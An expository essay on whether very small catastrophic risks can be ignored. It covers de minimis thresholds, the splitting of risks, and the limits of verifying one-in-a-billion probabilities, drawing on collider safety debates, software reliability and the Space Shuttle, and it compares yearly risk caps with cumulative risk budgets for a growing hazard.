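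Suppose a country of 10 million people has 20,000 towns of 500 people each, and a new chemical gives every resident a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of dying. Each town council ignores any risk with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing at least one resident. The chance of a death in any one town is about 500 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000, so all 20,000 councils ignore the chemical. Across the country, the expected toll is ten deaths, and the chance of at least one death is 1 − e^(−10), or more than 99.99 percent.

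A near-certain death is not negligible, so it seems that a national ministry should apply the cut-off to the risk across the whole population. Even then, it can repeat the mistake by assessing one chemical at a time. If it approves 5,000 chemicals over the years, and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing someone in the country, every chemical falls below the cut-off, yet the chance of at least one death is 92 percent. To avoid this, the ministry would have to know from the first assessment how many more chemicals will follow and how dangerous they will be, and a cut-off that requires such a forecast doesn't save attention. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that ordinary decision-makers cannot apply the rule to the total, and that even a perfectly rational one would need perfect foresight to do so.

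This second half of the dilemma overstates what a workable rule requires. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* recommends that a definition of negligible risk reflect the possibility of multiple sources. If the ministry is confident that there will never be more than 5,000 chemicals, it can divide its limit of 1 in 1,000 by 5,000 and ignore a chemical only if its risk is below 1 in 5 million. The ministry needs an upper bound on the number of chemicals, but it doesn't have to forecast each one. That bound is hardest to find when an activity is growing.

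Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because the total is the same however the country is divided. At $10 million a life, each of 20,000 councils would count the chemical as a $5,000 cost, for a total of $100 million, or the value of ten lives.

Dividing up the population doesn't lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, because each town faces the same probability as the whole world. But people can still split the risk by batch, year or company, or just by describing it in more detail. In Smith's example, a man wants to drill into a wall, and one in 10,000 similar houses contains asbestos. Half of those contain blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. With a cut-off of 1 in 15,000, he has to consider "asbestos" but may ignore "blue asbestos" and "brown asbestos", each of which has a probability of 1 in 20,000. If he describes the possible dust in enough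 detail, every outcome of drilling falls below the cut-off, including the harmless ones, which leaves no outcomes to use in his calculation.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also argue against rules that ignore small risks completely. In their example, two playground paints are identical except that one carries an extremely small risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the cut-off, the rule treats the paints as equally good, although the riskier paint is never better and is sometimes worse.

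### Peterson's incoherence argument

The problem of splitting also affects a well-known attempt to prove the precautionary principle incoherent. In Peterson's 2006 version of the principle, if two actions might lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes, people should prefer the action less likely to do so, as long as the difference in probability is large enough and the outcomes are "not negligibly unlikely". The last requirement is a negligibility cut-off. Peterson proved that this principle leads to a contradiction when combined with three other conditions he considered reasonable: preferences form a consistent ranking, nobody prefers an action whose results are never better and sometimes worse, and some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly offset a worse mix of non-fatal ones.

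Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects some of its premises. Someone who thinks no ordinary benefit can make up for a fatal outcome will reject the premise that the two can offset each other, so the contradiction is unsurprising. He also objects that Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. In his example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one method could kill the team in one way, with a 5 percent chance, and the other in ten ways, each with a 2 percent chance. Under Peterson's version, the team would compare 5 percent with 2 percent and choose the second method, although it is four times as dangerous. With a negligibility cut-off of 3 percent, the team would ignore all ten dangers and treat the second method as completely safe.

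Peterson replied to Boyer-Kassem, who stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). The counterexample is convincing, but it only shows that Peterson picked a poor version of the principle. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) proves further impossibility results for two other versions. These results illustrate how hard it is to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A threshold that allows special justifications is less vulnerable to this problem because it openly permits such trade-offs.

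### Knowledge as an extra condition

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend cut-offs as a practical tool. They note that the debate has mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and they also consider approaches that focus on uncertainty and knowledge. A rule of this kind would let people ignore a risk only if its probability is low and the knowledge behind that figure is strong. The strength of the knowledge matters because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare a coin that thorough testing has shown to be fair with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, but only the first figure is based on good evidence about the coin.

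Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded by clarifying their argument in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Their original article had already answered rules of this kind by arguing that the dilemma arises at every level of knowledge at which a cut-off applies. In the example of the 20,000 towns, each council could know the one-in-a-million figure exactly and the country would still lose about ten people. A knowledge condition therefore doesn't solve the problem of splitting, but it does stop people from ignoring a risk merely because somebody has guessed a low number, which is a real danger with a new technology.

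### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need a special explanation. A death on a drive to the shops would need one, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but a particular ticket winning a fair lottery would not, because some ticket had to win. Smith calls risk measured in this way "normic risk". He uses abnormality to decide which outcomes to consider, and probability to weight the ones that remain.

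This fits a strong moral intuition. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, despite the tiny risk of a fatal accident. Very few would get the painkillers by pointing a revolver at a stranger and pulling the trigger, even if the revolver was picked at random from a huge collection in which only one held a bullet, and a death was less likely than on the drive. A probability cut-off would let them ignore both risks, but under Smith's rule the possible death from the revolver always counts.

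Smith's rule also handles the asbestos example. He gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, with 0 the most normal, and "A or B" has the lower of A's and B's degrees. So if an outcome is normal enough to count, at least one of its parts must be too, however it is divided.

In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object that the playground example works just as well if the children's condition is abnormal instead of rare. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith proposes breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, which favours the safer paint. But the tie-break applies only when the options are otherwise exactly equal, so if the safer paint costs one cent more, his rule permits the committee to buy the less safe one.

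They also object that the rule would let people ignore diseases that are abnormal but cheap to treat, and extreme dangers such as very high levels of radon in a building. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Lyme disease would need a lot of explaining in someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite, but much less after a bite. Similarly, a high radon level would be abnormal if a thorough test had found nothing, but not just because levels are low on average. He accepts that the rule sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and thinks it should. Otherwise, someone choosing between two grocery shops would have to consider which route was more likely to cause a collision with a diplomat's car and, indirectly, a nuclear war.

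Smith himself raises an example that poses a more serious problem for growing risks. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so any single failure would be abnormal. By Smith's rule for "or", the roof's collapse would be no less abnormal than the failure of one support. Yet if each support has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 percent chance of collapsing. Smith leaves this problem open. By the same rule, if a runaway reaction in one of the plant's batches would be abnormal, a runaway reaction in any of a million batches would be just as abnormal. The company could then keep doubling its output, and the risk would never become large enough to count.

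### Letting the public choose

Wareham and Nardini (2015), in *Policy on Synthetic Biology*, propose using public deliberation to set the probability below which people will disregard a danger. They discuss the engineering of organisms, which could bring great medical benefits but might also cause an unstoppable catastrophe. They want to resolve the "precautionary paradox", their name for the charge that precaution forbids everything. Under their proposal, experts would assign probabilities to harmful outcomes by a Bayesian method, revising their degrees of belief as evidence comes in.

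Holm (2019), in *Precaution, threshold risk and public deliberation*, doubts that this method would give people the knowledge they need. He also objects to a hidden assumption that probability alone determines whether a risk is acceptable. The second objection is hard to answer because a single probability limit cannot suit both a minor illness and extinction. People's answers may also depend on how the question is asked, as they did in Slovic and colleagues' experiment on seat belts. Deliberation could still work for a narrower task, such as choosing a limit for one specified catastrophe over one specified period.

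### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

This is part of a wider dispute about tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues for discounting them. According to Smith, Monton holds that people are required to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, while Smith holds only that they are permitted to. Hayden Wilkinson argues the opposite in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). "Fanaticism" is his name for the view that any guaranteed benefit, however good, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough one. He defends this view, although it sounds absurd, because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

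One argument for fanaticism uses a chain of trades. Suppose that someone is sure to save one life, and that each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten but reduces the chance of success by 1 percent of its current value. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 2,062 of them the chance of saving anyone is only one in a billion. A person who prefers the original guarantee has to reject one of the trades or say that a series of improvements can make things worse. Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism can make the right choice today depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect.

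Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three implications that are hard to accept. "Reckless" theories recommend giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one. "Timid" theories allow people to turn down an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. "Non-transitive" theories deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

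A negligibility cut-off is timid, meaning that it can rule out a much larger benefit because its probability is slightly lower. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would refuse to exchange a 1.001-in-a-billion chance of saving 1,000 people for a 0.999-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion. The second chance is only 0.2 percent smaller, and the number of people who could be saved is eight million times as large.

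Officials can set a threshold for the plant without settling this dispute, at least if they count only present lives. The proposed threshold implies eight expected deaths a year, and officials routinely deal with numbers of that size. The paradoxes become pressing when the stakes have no clear limit, as with the mugger's threats, or when a calculation includes the 10^17 future lives in Kent's third limit.

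### What a cut-off can excuse when the risk is growing

The case for ignoring a small risk is strongest when the risk stays small. If the stranger's threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real today, there is no reason to expect a higher chance next year. But the plant's risk doubles every year and will pass a cut-off of one in 100 billion in year five, even if people have stopped calculating it.

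Officials should keep track of the risk even when their attention is limited. Studying the chemistry again might take a team of experts several months, and a very low probability can be a good reason not to do that this year, or not to buy expensive safety equipment. But the risk grows with the number of batches the plant makes, and somebody can count those in an afternoon. Officials who decide to do nothing now therefore still have to choose a date for looking again. If they check after one year, they will have ignored a cumulative risk of one in a trillion, and if they wait five years, 31 in a trillion.

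## Whether a probability of one in a billion can be established

These calculations assume that the chemists' estimate of the plant's risk is correct. The simplest way to check such an estimate is to count failures. If a process fails with probability p each time, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To exclude a given p with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough trials that a process with that failure rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing them all without failure. This happens when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So it takes about three billion trials without a failure to show, with that confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a billion.

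In its first year, the plant makes 1,000 batches. If nothing goes wrong, counting batches shows only that the risk per batch is below 3 in 1,000, while the chemists' figure is one in a quadrillion. Waiting doesn't help much, because output doubles every year, so each year's production is slightly larger than that of all earlier years combined. Even after decades without an accident, counting alone would show only that the chance of catastrophe in the coming year was below about 95 percent.

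### Testing software to one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a control program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this standard fails once every ten billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be about 114 years.

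Engineers can try to save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

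Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

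Testing can't rule out such shared faults at very low rates. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true joint rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement or give up verifying it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability.

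Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, propose a two-channel design that does not require measuring how often both channels fail together. It extends an approach in which one channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults. The system's failure rate is then at most the main channel's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the simple channel has a fault. If those figures are one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, this limit is one in 100 million. However, the one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement about how good the reasoning behind the simple channel is, and testing alone cannot establish it.

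Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a program handles only one input a month, and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the full test takes 16 days. That works because a simulated crash hurts nobody. The company cannot test its material this way, because a failed test of the real reaction would cause the catastrophe.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

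The case for the plant's safety therefore has to rest on chemistry rather than counting. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has found the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

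In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. She thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure. The total would still be one in a million if the report had put the risk at zero.

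The table shows how the total depends on the reader's two judgements when the reported risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument fails | Chance of catastrophe if it fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it. In practice, it raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher.

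There is no good measure of how often safety arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results. Both figures are loose guides, because most of the statistical errors were rounding and copying mistakes that often leave a conclusion intact, and many papers with serious errors are never retracted.

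Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A computer-checked proof can remove almost all mistakes of calculation, but it can't show that the theory or the model fits the world.

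### The collider figures

The supernova argument for the Brookhaven collider's safety gave a bound of two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the bound.

Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine that CERN was about to start. As an illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk had to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster after such a failure would have to be below 0.15 percent. Kent guessed that most people would accept at most ten expected deaths, and that limit would require a chance below 0.0015 percent.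 Ord and colleagues thought that nobody could assume such low values without a substantial further argument, and that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

One reply is to give several arguments, so that a mistake in one does not leave the conclusion unsupported. The physicists Giddings and Mangano did this in their 2008 study of whether the collider could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that such a black hole would decay almost at once according to several theories. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and a black hole that keeps its charge could not be dangerous when made in a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays. Finally, even a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or grow so fast that similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars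 that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues agree that the combination is much stronger than any of its parts. The size of the gain depends on whether the arguments can fail together. Two independent arguments that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing will both fail one time in a million. But if a tenth of the first argument's failures come from a mistake that also ruins the second, both will fail about one time in 10,000. Physicists share textbooks and methods, just as programmers do, so some shared mistakes are likely.

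A disaster might also be very unlikely even if the safety argument failed. Losing the argument only returns people to what they would have believed without it. For a collider to make a dangerous strangelet, three unlikely things must all be true. Suppose a physicist would give each a one-in-100 chance, given the ones before it, even without the evidence from cosmic rays. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is then one in a million, far below 0.15 percent. This seems to be the best answer to Ord and colleagues, though it relies on judgements that are hard to check. They note that models of strange matter give widely different predictions about its stability and charge.

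Some people worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept reported figures as they stand, and only a 10 percent chance that one in a billion should be read as one in a million, a reported probability of one in a billion becomes 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in ten million.

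### What survival can prove

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security, because nobody can look back and find that their planet was destroyed. Even if catastrophes sterilised a typical part of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone alive to examine the record would find that their own planet had escaped. This is an observer selection effect, which arises when only some possible histories leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of events that would have wiped them out.

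Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using evidence that could have been different while people were still alive to observe it. If black holes or strangelets had consumed Mars or Neptune, astronomers would still detect the planet's mass but would no longer see an ordinary planet. The other planets in the solar system have survived for 4.6 billion years, and many stars are older still.

This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If a typical region of space lasted only one billion years, about 1 in 150 regions would survive for five billion years and about 1 in 9,000 for 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that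 formed much earlier than the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom compare the Earth's formation date with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years.

They then divided this bound of one in a billion per year by 1,000 to get a bound for colliders of one in a trillion per year, because the Brookhaven review had suggested that any such disaster would happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would cause it. Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years when they identified and corrected the selection effect in its safety case.

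Kent soon objected to the correction in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He argued that an asteroid or a strangelet can only destroy a planet that already exists, so such dangers would not make early planets more common among survivors. He also pointed out that the factor of 1,000 falls to ten under the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion. Kent withdrew the comment two days later and promised a revised version. In a paper dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes in their first version. Their final argument uses the formation date to bound the risk of vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before its planets form. This answers Kent's first objection, but the factor of 1,000 remains an assumption.

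The one-in-a-billion bound covers only catastrophes whose rate does not depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms. The bound extends to colliders only because cosmic rays cause similar collisions. If the plant's material has never existed in nature, the age of the planets provides no evidence about its safety.

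In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also tested how much selection effects could distort this estimate. If extinction were very common, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early in their history. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety, unless observers always need a fixed and very long time to evolve.

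Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that survival is ordinary evidence of a low risk. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth threatened by supervolcanoes, and Jill, who studies it safely from Mars. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, but they know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk. Thomas thinks earlier writers noticed that survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions but overlooked that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

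In an online discussion of the paper opened by Rose (2024), one commenter supposed that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent. After one year of survival, the chance that the risk is 50 percent falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 36 percent, just as it would if the event were a rainstorm. The two leading theories of how to reason about one's own existence both give this answer in the simplest case. Some disagreement remained about which observers a person should count herself among, but Thomas's main point looks right. It is still not much help with a new technology, because even at face value, ten years without a catastrophe show only that a constant yearly risk is below about 26 percent.

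### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle provides a rare chance to compare official estimates of a very small risk with the outcome. After the loss of Challenger and its crew in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's estimates for the presidential commission investigating the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

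The engineers' figure was closer to the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that careful work might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

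By 2005, two of 113 Shuttle flights had ended in disaster, or 1 in 57, according to a *New York Times* figure quoted in *the numerology of risk in space flight*. The Shuttle had no further losses before it retired in 2011, after 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been about 1 in 1.6 million. At the engineers' figure, it was 31 percent. A small initial doubt about the official argument mattered far more than the official number. Someone who began 99.9 percent sure of the managers' figure, and gave the remaining 0.1 percent to the engineers', should have been 99.8 percent sure after those 113 flights that the engineers were right.

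Managers also treated successful flights as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a third of a seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the crack means that the design has failed, not that the bridge has a safety factor of three.

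### Asking experts and forecasters

When there are no past cases to count, people often ask experts for an estimate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates for threats to humanity's survival and found that nearly half of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Even when two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

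Some methods are meant to improve on a simple survey. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer some questions with known answers, and those who do well are given more weight. The Good Judgement Project tracked more than 2,000 forecasters and found a group of "superforecasters" who outperformed professional intelligence analysts, though their advantage shrank considerably for events more than a year away.

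Beard and colleagues favour wider use of structured discussion, which makes experts explain their reasoning and exposes them to evidence they may have missed. In one study, specialists in infectious disease at first disputed that a natural disease could kill a billion people. When the researcher asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, all but one gave up that position, and the remaining expert cited the public health response.

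No method can measure anyone's accuracy at one in a billion. Superforecasters earn their reputation through the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of one in a million scores 10^−12 and a forecast of one in a billion scores 10^−18, so both are almost indistinguishable from a perfect score of zero. Suppose a forecaster says "one in a billion" about events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. She would need to make about three million such forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the events happen. Prediction markets have the further problem that nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus asks people who forecast extinction to do so in good faith.

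Experts may be more useful for judging the chance that a safety argument is wrong. That chance is more likely to be one in 100 or one in 1,000 than one in a billion, and experts can compare the argument with past ones. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty fairly reliably. A panel could estimate how often similar arguments have failed and, separately, how likely a catastrophe would be if the current one failed.

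### What to demand instead of a certified number

A threshold can still work if nobody can certify that a risk is below it. A regulator can require a risk bound and treat it as if it were the true risk, as in Kent's test for the Brookhaven bounds. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) note that people who agree on an upper bound for a risk may be able to agree on its importance without establishing its actual probability. They cite an estimate that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 percent. They argue that the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to the risk, although some people take such a wide range as a reason to ignore it. Under a limit of 1 percent, a regulator who used the upper end would have to act.

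Another option is a safety factor, which requires the estimate to be well below the threshold. Shuttle managers were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, so a regulator might choose a factor of 1,000. For a threshold of one in a billion per year, the plant's estimated risk could then be no higher than one in a trillion. The plant would just meet this standard in its first year and fail it in its second.

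A safety factor suits errors in roughly known quantities, such as the strength of a beam. It gives little protection against argument failure, because a company with a flawed argument can claim one in a quintillion as easily as one in a trillion. The regulator should instead add an allowance for the chance that the argument is wrong. The chemists' own figure is a thousandth of the threshold. But if their argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would then be one in 1,000, the plant's total risk in its first year is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the threshold.

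Only a better argument can reduce the allowance, so a threshold can also set standards for the argument's quality. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently and looking for different theories and models that lead to the same answer. They also suggest that one team make its best estimate while a "red team" tries to show that the danger is real, and that each team then criticise the other's work. If a theory also predicts smaller and more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with what has happened.

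These measures would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the company produces a second argument as good as the first, and both are wrong one time in 10,000. If the yearly chance of catastrophe when both are wrong is still one in 1,000, the total risk is about one in ten million a year, or 100 times the threshold. The company could try to show that a runaway reaction would be unlikely even if both arguments were wrong. If it can't, the government can refuse permission, or it can raise the threshold to one in ten million and defend the 800 expected deaths a year that this would allow.

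## What happens to a fixed threshold when the risk grows

Suppose the chemists' argument is sound and the plant starts at a risk of one in a trillion per year. The government then doesn't need to allow for error, but the risk still doubles every year while the threshold stays at one in a billion.

If a hazard rate starts at h₀ and grows smoothly at a rate g, it reaches h(t) after t years, and the total hazard H(t) is the area under that curve:

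h(t) = h₀ × e^(gt)

H(t) = (h(t) − h₀) ÷ g

A rate that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.693. It grows a thousandfold in 9.97 years, which is when the plant reaches the threshold. The total hazard by then is 999 trillionths divided by 0.693, which gives a cumulative risk of 1.44 in a billion. When output jumped once each New Year, the risk over ten years was only 1.02 in a billion. The risk is higher with smooth growth because output starts rising on the first day.

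After the first few years, h₀ is too small to matter, and the cumulative risk H is roughly the current rate divided by g. For the plant, that equals 1.44 years of risk at the current rate, however long the plant has been running. Half of the cumulative risk comes from the latest year and 90 percent from the latest 3.3 years.

| Years since the start | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk so far |
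|---|---|---|
| 9.97 | 1 in a billion | 1.4 in a billion |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| 30 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 650 |
| 39 | 0.55 | 55 percent |

No real plant would keep doubling for 39 years, because it would run out of customers or raw materials. But demand may not level off until long after the risk has passed the threshold. Ten years after passing it, the risk is about one in a million per year, and 99.9 percent of the cumulative risk has come from those ten years.

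When the plant crosses the threshold depends only weakly on the risk estimate. If every batch is ten times as dangerous as the chemists think, the plant crosses 3.3 years earlier. The growth rate matters more, since a plant that doubles its output every six months crosses in five years. Uncertainty about growth also raises the expected risk. If output is equally likely to double every year or every two years, the average of the two hazard rates after 20 years is about one in 2 million, about 50 times the rate that an 18-month doubling time would give.

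### Capping the rate or the total

The government's threshold caps the plant's yearly risk. If the plant grows until it reaches the cap and then holds its output steady, it never breaks the rule, but its cumulative risk keeps rising. That risk reaches about 1 in 11 million after a century, 0.1 percent after a million years and 63 percent after a billion. Larger risks add up much sooner. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

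The splitting problem also recurs, because a thousand activities, each at the cap, carry a combined risk of one in a million per year.

A risk budget limits the total risk instead. Suppose the government allows the plant a cumulative risk of 1 in 10 million per century, the same total as a constant risk of one in a billion per year. If output keeps doubling, the plant uses up the whole budget in 16 years. Its annual risk is then 69 times the yearly cap, and it has to close for the other 84 years.

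People want an irreversible catastrophe never to happen, so the total risk is closer to what they care about than the yearly risk. A yearly cap can allow very different totals. If the plant's output doubled every ten years instead of every year, it would reach the cap after a century, having built up ten times as much cumulative risk. The budget would account for this difference. Each batch carries a risk of 10^−15, so the budget allows 100 million batches, however quickly the company makes them.

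But a budget is harder to enforce than a yearly limit. An inspector can check this year's rate from this year's output, while a budget lets a fast-growing company put off reaching its limit until it is large, profitable and hard to shut down. The choice of period is also arbitrary, and a company that expects a new budget every century has little reason to save any of the old one. It therefore makes sense to set one budget for all such activities and divide it into yearly caps. If the total were one in a million per century, ten activities could each run at one in a billion per year for the whole century, and an eleventh could start only if the others reduced their risk.

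### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would reject both kinds of limit. They argue that no genuine risk of ruin is acceptable, however small. By ruin they mean an irreversible loss, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can no longer play. Someone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will "eventually go bust with probability 1". If the first gamble seemed reasonable, the next one will too, so they conclude that people must treat any such risk as if ruin were inevitable.

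If the risk per gamble never falls, the chance of surviving every gamble shrinks towards zero as the number of gambles grows. At a risk of one in 10,000 per gamble, the figure Taleb and colleagues mention, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 gambles. At a risk of one in a billion per year, reaching that point takes about 693 million years.

But ruin is certain only if the total hazard grows without limit, and a falling hazard can have a finite total. Suppose the company keeps doubling its output each year while its chemists cut the risk per batch by 60 percent a year. Each year's risk is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, times the previous year's. The risks over all future years add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 trillionths, so the plant could run forever with a 5-in-a-trillion chance of causing the catastrophe.

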